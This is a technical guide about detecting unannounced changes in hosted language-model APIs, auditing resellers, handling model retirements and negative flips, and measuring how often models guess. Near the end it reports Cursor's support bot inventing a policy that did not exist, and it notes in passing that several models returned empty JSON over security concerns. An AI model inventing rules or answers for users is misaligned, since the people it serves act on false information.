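Providers usually have sensible reasons for these changes. Google presented 05-06 as an improvement that required no work from developers. V4.1 Flash let DeepSeek serve more people at a lower cost, and V3.1-Terminus fixed a tendency to mix Chinese and English. Anthropic wrote its new token-ranking code to correct an earlier error. Running fewer old models also frees computers for newer ones.

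A provider judges these changes by benchmarks and by the experience of many customers, while the shop needs one prompt to keep working on one kind of email. Ma and colleagues' study of GPT-3.5 showed that these can diverge, since the same update raised accuracy with one prompt and lowered it with another.

Staying on the same model can also be expensive. After DeepSeek cancelled its plan, customers could keep using V4 Pro, but its off-peak price was 4.5 yuan per million uncached input tokens and 13.5 yuan per million output tokens, compared with 1 yuan and 4 yuan for V4.1 Flash. A customer whose program worked equally well on both would have paid more than three times as much to avoid switching.

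## Detecting a change nobody announced

The shop's log is the easiest place to look for signs of a changed model. The model name in each response can show that requests now go to a different model. Token counts, delay and cost show whether the model has started to reason for longer. Refusals, unfinished answers and schema errors show whether it still returns usable records. Corrections from staff and customers are the best evidence of harm, but they may arrive days later.

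These signs can appear even when the model name stays the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a hosted model set to low effort reasoned before 59% of its answers in June, but before none of them when the researchers later repeated the experiment with the same name and setting. One of their measures halved while a related one stayed the same, so a single overall score could have hidden the change.

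Counts of reason codes can also reveal a change. If 5% of the refund reader's 10,000 daily emails normally come back as OTHER, and the emails are independent, the count should stay between about 457 and 543 on most days. A rise to 6% would stand out on the first day. But a product with an unusual fault could cause the same rise, so the shop also needs a test that uses the same emails each time.

### Probe sets

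A probe set is a fixed set of inputs the shop sends to the model at intervals. If staff have written down the right answers, the shop can track the share the model gets right.

*PRISM* (2026) describes a system for business chatbots that reruns its whole test suite every day. The system treats any newly failing test as drift and drafts a new prompt for a person to review. But because a model's output varies, some test in a large suite will usually fail by chance, and the system would keep drafting replacements for prompts that hadn't got worse. The shop should compare pass rates instead.

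Pass rates reveal only fairly large changes, however. Suppose the shop fills its probe set with harder emails, of which the model normally gets 95% right. A fault then sends some requests to servers where accuracy is ten points lower. With the shares from Anthropic's 2025 routing bug, overall accuracy would fall by

0.008 × 10 = 0.08 points

at first, and by

0.16 × 10 = 1.6 points

in the worst hour. To have an 80% chance of detecting the larger fall, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the shop would need

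(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.934 × 0.066) / 0.016² ≈ 3,300 inputs

in each period it compares. The smaller fall would take about 1.2 million.

A daily probe of 200 requests would probably miss the fault both in the worst hour and when only 0.8% of requests are affected. The probe normally produces about 10 errors, give or take 3. In the worst hour, 32 of the 200 requests would reach the faulty servers and add about 3 errors, which is within normal variation, so the chance of an alarm would be about 10%. With 0.8% of requests affected, the chance would be 5%, the same as when nothing is wrong.

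Sending the same 200 emails every day helps, because many of the same ones fail each time. If 1% of answers normally change from right to wrong between runs, and another 1% change from wrong to right, the shop needs about 1,100 inputs. With 200, it has a 22% chance of noticing the larger fall. But the 16% figure comes from a single hour, so a daily probe would also have to run at the right time. Sending 3,300 probes every hour would cost about $58,000 a year at the assumed price, eight times the refund reader's fees.

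### Model equality tests

The shop can also look for a change without knowing the right answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, ask whether two samples of text come from the same distribution. The samples could be last month's responses and today's. Their test works like this:

1. Collect several responses to each prompt from both periods.
2. For each pair of responses to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same token or character. Call this count k.
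3. Compare the average k within each period with the average k between periods:

   D = mean k(y, y′) + mean k(z, z′) − 2 × mean k(y, z)

   where y and y′ are old responses, and z and z′ are new ones.
4. Shuffle the old and new responses together, split them at random, and compute D again. After 1,000 shuffles, the share that gave a D at least as large as the real one is the p-value.

Suppose the model used to answer one email with DAMAGED 90% of the time and LATE 10%, and now the split is 60% to 40%. If each code is one token, D is

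0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18

whereas it would be close to zero if nothing had changed. The statistic is an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions.

In simulations, the test compared open models with versions altered by lowering the precision of their weights or adding a hidden watermark to their text. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 responses to each, it had a median power of 77.4% at a 5% false-alarm rate. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (each one model offered by one provider) that served Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this and state that no provider saw the results before publication.

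A different distribution isn't necessarily worse. On a coding task, D explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences between endpoints. Harmless causes are also common. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that replacing only the routine that computes attention, one step of the model's calculation, changed the text on 39% to 55% of prompts. If the refund reader began to write 35.0 instead of 35.00, a test on the raw text would flag a change even though every customer got the right amount. The shop can avoid this false alarm by comparing parsed fields.

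The test can also miss a fault that affects few requests. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed responses from a compressed Llama model and the original. When 20% came from the compressed model, the test's power fell to about 5%, no better than chance. For smaller models, power stayed below 20% even when every response came from the compressed version. Both results are far below Gao and colleagues' median, although both studies used 25 Wikipedia prompts and 50-token answers. The shop should therefore measure the test's power on its own prompts.

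### Token probabilities and near-ties

If the probability of DAMAGED falls from 90% to 80%, the next response will probably still be DAMAGED. A caller who can see the probability will notice the change much sooner than one who sees only the response.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and request one token of output, along with the logarithms of the most likely tokens' probabilities. They repeat this several times in each period and average the values for each token. The test statistic is

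S = (1/m) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where aᵢ and bᵢ are token i's averages in the two periods, and m is the number of tokens. Shuffling gives a p-value, as before. The averaging is necessary because rounding makes the probabilities vary between identical requests. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found that this variation is largest for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9.

Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small models, many with tiny changes, and compared three methods of detecting the changes. The score below is the chance that a method's statistic is higher for an altered model than for an unchanged one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

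| Method | Score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions, marked right or wrong | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality test | 0.670 | $146 |
| Token probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The uncertainty intervals for the algebra questions and the token probabilities overlap widely, so the clearest advantage of tracking probabilities is that it costs less. The researchers then checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They set a high threshold, 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's recent average, and still found 37 suspected changes, including 34 in open models and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. None of the four providers they contacted about earlier suspected changes gave details, so nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 were real.

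Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter returned probabilities at all. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore use inputs for which the two leading tokens are almost tied. If their scores differ by g, the leading token's probability at temperature T is

1 / (1 + exp(−g / T))

The probability is 50% at an exact tie. If a model change moves g from 0 to 0.05, the probability rises to 99.3% at a temperature of 0.01, and a few requests are enough to detect the change. At temperature 1 it rises only to 51.2%, which would take about 25,000 requests per period to detect.

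The researchers looked for inputs that get more than one answer at temperature zero by sending very short prompts three times each. They found some for up to 78% of 131 endpoints. Checking five of these inputs three times an hour would cost $2.20 a year, with a detection score of 0.9 on a similar set of altered models. In a 23-day trial with daily checks on 53 endpoints, they found eight lasting changes. Together AI's change log confirmed one of them, which happened when the company redirected an old Mistral model's name to a different model.

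The method requires a temperature at or near zero, which GPT-6 Astra and the October version of Anthropic's API don't let callers set. A team that uses either one has to rely on text sampled at the default temperature.

### Auditing sellers

A company that resells access to models could save money by substituting a cheaper one, and simple checks don't reliably expose this. Cai and colleagues found that asking a model its name revealed at best its family, and that benchmark scores barely separated compressed models from the originals. Comparing a provider's output with a local copy's at temperature zero also failed, because the two never matched exactly in 100 queries, even when the provider was honest.

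*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to use a local copy of the model. For each prompt, the auditor takes one response from the seller and many from the copy, scores each response by how likely its tokens are under the copy, and records the rank of the seller's response on a scale from 0 to 1. If the models are the same, the ranks spread evenly across that scale. This test had more statistical power than the equality test for the same number of paid requests, but it works only for models that anyone can download.

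Two newer methods also cover closed models, if the auditor can query a trusted endpoint. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to pick from a short list, such as letters or numbers, because models have different favourites. They send five such prompts 50 times each and compare the counts with stored ones, using the chi-squared statistic

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

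They then combine the five p-values, giving small ones the most weight. If one prompt gives 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined value is 0.005. For the four models they examined most closely, the verdict was right more than 99.5% of the time, and an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048. But changed settings also caused alarms. For example, DeepSeek's Flash model failed nearly every audit when asked for JSON or lower-case answers, although the model was the same.

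*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit designed to ignore such differences. The researchers ask obscure numerical questions that the genuine model answers consistently, even if wrongly, and count how often the seller's answers differ from that model's. The audit caught all 155 substitutions that could have saved a seller money or effort, with no false alarms in 16 honest cases. When they varied the standing instructions and temperature, it raised no false alarms in 30 honest cases, while the equality test raised 29. Auditing GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, excluding the cost of preparing the questions.

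In the field, their audit flagged 7 of 28 endpoints at six resellers, and six of the seven were sold as Claude models. A flag doesn't prove fraud, because the reseller may have changed something other than the model. The audit can also miss cases where only some requests go to another model. That share had to reach between 15% and 55% before the audit caught 95% of cases, so it would miss a fault that misrouted 0.8% of requests.

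Honest hosts of the same open model can also differ a lot in accuracy and speed. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 endpoints for gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model. Their scores on a mathematics competition ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%, and the fastest endpoint was 12 times as fast as the slowest. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) found almost no correlation between price and accuracy. The program that runs the model can cause such differences in accuracy. In *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), changing only that program moved one small model's score on school mathematics by up to 16.6 points.

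### Changed emails or a changed model

Suppose the share of OTHER rises from 5% in May to 8% this week. To find the cause, the shop can replay May's stored requests, with the same instructions, schema and settings, and count again:

- If OTHER is now 8% of May's emails, the model or the system serving it has changed.
- If it is still 5%, customers are probably writing different emails.
- If it is 6%, the model accounts for about one point of the rise and the emails for the other two.

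If the shop replays the emails with today's prompt instead, it also tests its own edits, and can't tell them from the provider's.

The total can stay the same while individual answers change, so the shop should also compare them one by one. *RADE* (2026) suggests the statistic

D = P(old outcome ≠ new outcome)

Suppose the shop replays 2,000 emails and 7% get a different reason code, compared with 2% when it ran the same emails twice in one day. About five percentage points need an explanation. *RADE* points out that a changed outcome may be an improvement. Staff can read all 140 changed records in under two and a half hours and decide whether each change is for the better.

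Replaying old emails can't reveal a change that affects only new kinds of email, such as complaints about a product the shop didn't sell in May. To detect such a change, staff have to label recent emails. The shop also needs either permission to keep the old emails or a set with the personal details replaced.

### Choosing an alarm threshold

A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate produces about 18 false alarms a year. Testing after every new result is worse. *Who Drifted* (2026) found that a common version of this practice raised a false alarm in 67% of unchanged streams of results on one dataset and 75% on another. A method that accounts for continuous checking raised one in about 3%.

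*When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) explains how such methods work. The shop starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by a factor after each probe. It chooses the factors so that, if nothing has changed, the score stays the same on average. The chance that the score ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, however long the shop keeps checking. To watch for a fall in accuracy from 95% to 93.4%, it could use

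wrong answer: 0.066 / 0.05 = 1.32

right answer: 0.934 / 0.95 ≈ 0.983

and sound the alarm at 20, for a 5% lifetime chance of a false alarm. If the fault lasted, the alarm would take about 1,200 probes on average, or six days at 200 a day. This is fewer than 3,300 because the method looks only for a fall and treats the 95% as known. The shop would have to measure that baseline well and draw each day's probes at random from a large labelled pool. The 0.08-point fall would still take about six years to detect.

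The best threshold depends on the consequences of late alarms and false alarms. Suppose the fault makes 160 more records wrong each day, at a cost of $10 each. Lowering the threshold from 20 to 5 would raise the alarm almost three days earlier and save about $4,500. It would also increase the lifetime chance of a false alarm to as much as 20%, but checking a false alarm takes only a replay and a few hours of reading. A team that watches ten signals should multiply the threshold by ten to keep the overall false-alarm rate the same.

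### When an alarm sounds

The shop could respond in this order:

1. Check its own recent changes to the prompt, code and libraries, then the model name in the responses and the provider's status page and change log.
2. Run the probes again with new requests. One failed case proves little. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests a silent change at the provider, but ordinary variation could explain it too.
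3. Replay stored requests to separate a changed model from changed emails. If a model marks the probes, rerun it on its saved examples as well, in case the judge has changed.
4. Have staff read a sample of the changed records. If the changes are harmless, the shop can record them and carry on.
5. If they are harmful, send the affected kinds of email to staff, and tell everyone on the list of consumers.
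6. Recheck the records produced since the last good probe. With a daily probe that could be 10,000 emails, and more if the fault was too small to trigger an alarm at once.
7. Send the provider a few failing requests with their IDs and times.
8. Measure a new baseline only after deciding to accept the new behaviour. If the baseline updates automatically, a lasting fault soon counts as normal and the alarm stops.

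## Moving to a new model version

A snapshot protects the shop from some of these changes, but only until the provider retires it. A team that pins a hosted snapshot has to deal with all the differences at once, by a date the provider chose. By contrast, a programmer who dislikes the new version of an ordinary library can keep using the old copy for years.

### Notice periods

OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice before the company retires a generally available model, and at least three months for specialised variants, such as models for coding. Preview models can get as little as two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models.

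The lifetimes below start from the date in each snapshot's name.

| Model | Snapshot date | Notice | Retirement | Lifetime | Length of notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Aug 5, 2025 | June 5, 2026 | Aug 5, 2026 | 12 months | 61 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sept 29, 2025 | Sept 30, 2026 | Nov 30, 2026 | 14 months | 61 days |
| GPT-5 | Aug 7, 2025 | June 11, 2026 | Dec 11, 2026 | 16 months | 183 days |
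| GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | Oct 14, 2026 | Jan 14, 2027 | 21 months | 92 days |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | Aug 6, 2024 | Oct 14, 2026 | Jan 14, 2027 | 29 months | 92 days |

A team that adopted Claude Sonnet 4.5 six months after its release had to move again within eight months. Anthropic also publishes the earliest date it may retire each active model. For Claude Haiku 4.5 that date was October 15, 2026, so Anthropic can now retire it with 60 days' notice.

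GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got three months' notice, half of what OpenAI promises for generally available models. The exception for safety or compliance would allow the shorter notice, but OpenAI lists the dates without giving a reason. OpenAI might also count these models as specialised variants, though that would be odd, since its own examples are chat, coding and research versions. According to endoflife.date, a site that tracks product lifetimes, OpenAI gave six months' notice, from April 22 to October 23, 2026, for a group of older models that included the first version of GPT-4o. A team that expected the same notice for the later versions had only half the time it had counted on.

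The same snapshot can also have different retirement dates depending on who sells it. According to an answer on Microsoft Learn, the retirement date for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on Azure is March 31, 2026 for standard deployments and October 1 for several other deployment types. Customers who use it directly through OpenAI have until January.

When OpenAI retires a model, it also shuts down any versions that customers have fine-tuned, meaning trained further on their own examples. From January 6, 2027, customers won't be able to fine-tune a replacement through OpenAI's self-service platform. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer objected to losing fine-tuned models that many people had spent a disproportionate amount of time adjusting.

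OpenAI set November 30, 2026 as the end date for both its stored prompts and its evaluation tools. A team that kept its prompt and its tests there had to move them before it could use them to compare models.

### Late migrations

Many developers replace a model only after its provider has shut it down. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub for code changes that replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. After correcting for false matches, Kim estimates that developers made 82% of these changes after the shutdown date.

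Two people checked a sample by hand and classed 40% of the late changes as repairs to a program in use, 45% as planned changes that mentioned no breakage, and 14% as tidying of model lists. Some of the programs were also probably not in active use, so the 82% figure doesn't mean that 82% of them broke.

Longer notice seems to help developers make changes on time, but the evidence is limited. When OpenAI gave a year's notice for one interface, developers made 14% of the changes late, compared with 79% to 98% for Claude models with 60 to 114 days' notice. But for four OpenAI retirements with about six months' notice, the late share ranged from 59% to 97%. Leaving the interface with a year's notice also meant rewriting code, which may have made developers plan ahead.

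In 8% of the genuine migrations, the program had failed silently after its model was retired, because it caught the error and kept running. One program that identified dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time. The refund reader's contract prevents this by requiring that failed requests go to staff and forbidding default values.

Most of the fixes were short. Programs that only sent prompts needed a median of six new lines, while those with fine-tuned models needed 693. Only 4.5% of the messages describing the changes mentioned an evaluation or regression suite. Many developers may therefore have updated the model name without checking whether the answers had changed.

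Sometimes changing the model name is enough. *LLMs for Mortals 6 months later* (Wheeler, 2026) describes rerunning the 264 code cells in a programming book about six months after its release. Three of the models had been retired. After Wheeler replaced them, all the cells ran, which suggests that the interfaces change more slowly than the models.

But the replacements don't last long either. Wheeler chose Claude Opus 4.5 for some examples and Sonnet 4.5 for others. Sonnet 4.5 is no longer available, and Anthropic will retire Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027. Many of the other examples use GPT-4o mini, which will be retired on January 14, 2027. The book's examples also all set the temperature to zero, which many newer models don't allow.

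### Negative flips

Code that runs can still return worse answers, even from a better model. Suppose the old model reads 94% of 10,000 emails correctly and the new one reads 96%. (Both are worse than the shop's reader, which makes the effect easier to see.) The results could break down like this:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 9,100 | 300 |
| Old model wrong | 500 | 100 |

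The new model fixes 500 errors and makes 300 new ones. Each of those 300 is a negative flip, an input that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. The change in accuracy is the difference between the two rates:

500 / 10,000 − 300 / 10,000 = 5% − 3% = 2 percentage points

The same gain could come from 200 fixes and no negative flips, or from 600 fixes and 400 negative flips, so the average doesn't show how many answers got worse. In the example above, three quarters of the new model's 400 errors are new. Staff won't know to look for them, and scripts that correct the old errors won't catch them.

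The new errors can also cost more than the old ones. Suppose 100 of the 300 flips are wrong amounts, which cost $20 each to correct, while the other 200 flips and all 500 fixes involve reason codes, which cost $2 each. The fixes save $1,000 but the flips cost $2,400, so the shop loses $1,400 by switching to the more accurate model.

Some flips are only random variation. To separate these from real changes, Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, ran 900 benchmark questions 50 times each on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They counted a question as reliably worse if its share of right answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant. Even where the overall score rose, 4.4% to 8.3% of questions were reliably worse. The share should be lower for the refund reader, because Xu and Wu deliberately chose benchmarks on which the models' answers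 varied.

A single run of each model would not have identified the regressions reliably. Comparing one answer per question from each model showed 175 changes from right to wrong, but only 87 of these were reliable regressions, and the comparison missed another 115.

As in the dispute over GPT-4's code, the measured change also depended on how answers were scored. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but by only 0.04 points under marking that ignored small differences in format.

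### Preventing flips

A model's developer can reduce negative flips during training. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri et al., 2024) studied pairs of open models with small sets of extra weights trained for particular tasks. Between Llama 1 and Llama 2, accuracy on a language-understanding test rose only from 72.7% to 72.9%, but 10.3% of answers went from right to wrong.

They then trained the new model's extra weights further. Wherever the model would have predicted the wrong token, the training moved its probabilities towards the old model's, and everywhere else towards the new model's. Negative flips fell by about 40%, to 6.1%, and accuracy rose to 79.5%. The method helped much less when the new model was far better than the old one, and in one case flips increased slightly.

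This requires the weights of both models, so the shop can't do it with a hosted model. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested signals for predicting which answers would flip, such as low confidence or a large difference between the two versions' probabilities. No signal was best for every task and every update. They also tried sending the riskiest inputs back to the old model, which works only while that model is still available.

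Changing other components can cause flips too. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures the flips that occur when a team keeps its language model and replaces only the search system that supplies it with documents.

### Moving the prompt

Rewriting the prompt can sometimes fix what a model update broke. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes a program by the company Tursio that turns questions into database queries. Its prompts passed every test with GPT-4-32k, but only 98% with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5 preview. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally. For example, it no longer inferred that a question about a change "over time" needed results in date order. New prompts with explicit rules and examples brought GPT-4.1 back to 100%.

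The old prompts already passed every test, so a new model could only match that result or do worse. Tursio's procedure also has programmers edit the prompts until the tests pass, so a 100% pass rate is expected. The company sensibly built a second set of 110 questions, including harder ones, from its customers' queries for future migrations.

Other teams have needed fewer changes. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe having to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month for the software company Verint. They tested 11 candidates and dropped two that couldn't keep to the required output format. For the rest, they had a model judge the answers, then corrected its scores using a sample that three people had marked, because the judge accepted about 38% of the wrong answers on Verint's own test questions.

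They chose Qwen3-32B, an open model, because its share of correct answers was an estimated 6 to 10 percentage points higher than Claude 3 Haiku's. It needed only some extra examples of the output format. For another finalist, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, they tried to improve the prompt by hand and with two automatic tools, but none of the new prompts was clearly better than the one for Claude 3 Haiku.

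*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) provides similar evidence. It optimised prompts for 11 models on a reasoning test and gave each prompt to the other models. Their accuracy was on average 1.4% lower than with their ordinary prompts, so the tuning didn't transfer but did little harm. The shop should therefore start with its existing prompt and change only the parts that fail.

### A 60-day migration

If Anthropic announced the retirement of the refund reader's model today, the shop could divide the minimum notice like this:

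1. Make an inventory (days 1 to 3). The shop searches its code and usage records for the model's name, including any judge that uses the same model. Anthropic's customers can export their usage by key and model. OpenAI's interface reports shutdown dates, so a script can check them daily and warn the team months ahead.
2. Replay old requests (days 4 to 7). The shop sends stored emails to both models, at first changing only the model name and any settings the new model rejects. It then reruns the emails whose answers changed, several times on each model, to separate real flips from random variation.
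3. Compare the results by risk group (days 8 to 17). Staff check a new sample of 3,000 records against the contract. They count wrong amounts, wrong reasons and format errors separately. They also check that the mix of reason codes still suits the fraud score.
4. Adjust the prompt (days 18 to 28). Programmers work on the groups that got worse, then test the final version on emails they have held back.
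5. Run both models in parallel (days 29 to 35). Every new email goes to both, but the payments system receives only the old model's record. The extra calls cost $140 for the week. Unlike a replay, this covers this week's emails and shows whether the new model is fast enough at busy times.
6. Release gradually (days 36 to 49). The new model handles 1% of emails, then 10%, 50% and all of them. The shop assigns emails by order number, so two emails about the same order go to the same model.
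7. Keep a way back (until day 60). The old model name, prompt, settings and parsing code stay together as one release, and a single switch restores all of them.

The 1% stage limits the damage from a serious fault but won't reveal a rare one. It covers 100 emails a day. If the new model makes a very expensive mistake on one email in 1,000, the chance of seeing it that day is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

Switching back also doesn't recover money the shop has already paid out. Staff can use the model names in the log to find the records the new model produced. The shop has to warn the reader's consumers before the first stage, and a component that affects anyone's safety needs new approval.

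Once the provider retires the old model, a team can no longer switch back to it. One that finishes the move on day 59 has one day to find a problem and reverse the change, so the plan leaves 11 days. The shop could keep its 600 rules as a last resort, since no provider can retire them.

### Compatibility gates

*Test Before You Deploy* proposes a formal rule for deciding, from the comparison, whether to deploy a new version. The team first writes a production contract with measurable limits, then groups its tests by risk. A compatibility gate blocks the new version if any group misses its limit, even if the average has improved. In the paper's example, more than 95% of database code tests must pass, every JSON output must have the right format, and no code may fail a security check.

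The researchers tested the idea with 25 prompts for writing code, entering each by hand three to five times in the web interfaces of seven Claude models. Code for logins and database queries was mostly stable, but structured output varied more. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt required Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. On a prompt with missing data, Haiku 3.5 produced the JSON, while three newer models returned empty JSON because of security concerns.

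These examples show why a format needs its own limit, but the trial is too small to show that gates work. Five successful runs of one prompt are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%, since 0.55⁵ ≈ 5%. The web interface also adds its own instructions, hides the exact model version and offers no fixed settings. Some comparisons were between a small model and a large one, where differences are less surprising than between successive versions. The researchers say they chose their limits by intuition, and they leave open how to set them when outputs vary.

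A gate also can't delay the old version's retirement. If the new version fails and the old one shuts down next week, the shop has to use another model, return to its rules or have staff read the emails. It should choose among these before the tests begin, because a team with no alternative will be tempted to lower the limit.

### Losing access for other reasons

A customer can lose access to a model that its provider is still willing to sell. The US Department of Defense and Anthropic failed to agree on how the military could use Claude. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. The department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk,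 which restricts the use of Claude by the military and by contractors on Pentagon work.

Anthropic challenged the restrictions in two courts because the department had used two legal bases. In August 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. Anthropic then asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

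On November 20, when the full court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. Morse points out that the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Contractors have to plan for either result, and CCIA, a technology industry group, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves them with more uncertainty.

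The refund reader isn't Pentagon work, so these restrictions don't affect it. But a contractor that used Claude in 20 programs would need to know which of them served a Pentagon contract, so an inventory should record the purpose of each call as well as the model. Testing a second provider's model in advance also helps, since a newer model from the same company would face the same restriction. Few developers seem to plan for this. Kim found that only 8% of migrations switched provider, though another 16% added a second one.

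### Running an open model

A team that downloads an open model can keep using it as long as the team has a machine that can run it. No provider can retire that copy or point its name to a different model. The team can also use methods that need the weights, such as training the new version to avoid negative flips (errors on inputs the old version handled correctly), and can keep the old version running beside the new one.

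The cost depends mostly on how many hours the machine runs. Suppose a suitable server rents for $2 an hour and needs ten days of a programmer's time a year, at $600 a day:

| US dollars a year | Hosted model | Own server, all day | Own server, three hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fees or server | 7,300 | 17,520 | 2,190 |
| Migration or server upkeep | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Total | 13,300 | 23,520 | 8,190 |

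Refunds can wait until the evening, so the shop might save money by running the server for three hours a day. A service that has to answer immediately would need the server all day, and probably a spare. Sharing the server among several programs would lower the cost for each. Verint ruled out some models because of the cost of dedicated hosting outside the United States.

With the weights frozen, the team still has to install security updates, and a new serving program or graphics processor can change some of the model's answers. Customers will also write about products and couriers that didn't exist when the developers trained the model. The team will eventually want a better model, but it can choose when to move and keep the old one until it has confirmed that the new one works.

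A shop can compromise by renting an open model from a hosting company. The host can still change its software or stop offering the model, but the shop could then take the same weights to another host. Wheeler was surprised by how good open models had become, and notes that companies now serve them from the United States, which matters to customers who can't send data abroad.

The cheapest protection for the refund reader is probably to keep using a hosted model and store a copy of an open one that has passed the same tests. The copy costs almost nothing until the shop needs it, but the shop has to rerun the tests on both models whenever it changes the prompt.

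## Limiting the harm when a call goes wrong

The refund reader will misread some emails whichever model it uses. The harm depends on whether anybody notices the mistake before the shop sends the money, and on how large a refund a wrong record can trigger.

Most of the old parser's failures were visible, because the emails it couldn't read went to staff. If an email mentions two prices and doesn't make clear which one the customer wants back, the model call may fail silently by picking one.

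### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by an independent firm, asks models factual questions on subjects such as law, health and business. It measures how often a model that doesn't get the right answer gives a wrong one instead of declining:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly right + declined)

The firm calls this the hallucination rate. The figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

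| Model | Reasoning effort | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |

The rate excludes questions the model answered correctly, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% doesn't mean it got 59% of all questions wrong. The firm's other scores imply that Claude Opus 5.5 answered about 65% of all questions correctly and 17% wrongly, while Gemini 4 Argon answered 48% correctly and 2% wrongly. Argon might therefore be safer for a payments system, since it gave far fewer wrong answers.

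One cause may be how developers grade models. Artificial Analysis (2025) points out that a test with no penalty for wrong answers rewards a model for attempting every question.

These questions test memory, whereas a refund email usually contains the answer, so the rates don't apply directly. They are most relevant to emails that leave out something the model needs. If 100 emails a day named no amount, and the models guessed as often as in the test, Argon would invent 4 amounts a day and GPT-6.2 Astra would invent 59. The shop can measure its own rate with the earlier test, which removes the amount from an email.

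A new model or setting can sharply change how often a model guesses. Artificial Analysis reported that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, but it rose again with GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini 4 Carbon guessed 4% of the time at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

### Wrong answers in use

In 2025, the US Department of Government Efficiency used a model to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. According to the AI Incident Database, it was supposed to extract details such as each contract's number and total value from its text. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although ProPublica found that some were worth as little as $35,000.

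Simple code could have caught this by counting repeated values, which would have shown about 1,100 contracts with the same price. It could also have checked the values against those the US government publishes online for most of its contracts. Sahil Lavingia, the engineer who wrote the tool, acknowledged its flaws and told ProPublica that he knew other people would vet the list. After ProPublica reported on the cancellations, two senators asked the department's inspector general to investigate them, but it is unclear how much the wrong values influenced the decisions to cancel.

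A model can also invent a rule. In April 2025, some users of the code editor Cursor found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. The company's AI support bot told those who wrote in that this was a new policy. Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell wrote on Reddit that no such policy existed. A templated reply could have been irrelevant, but it would have included only policies that someone at the company had written.

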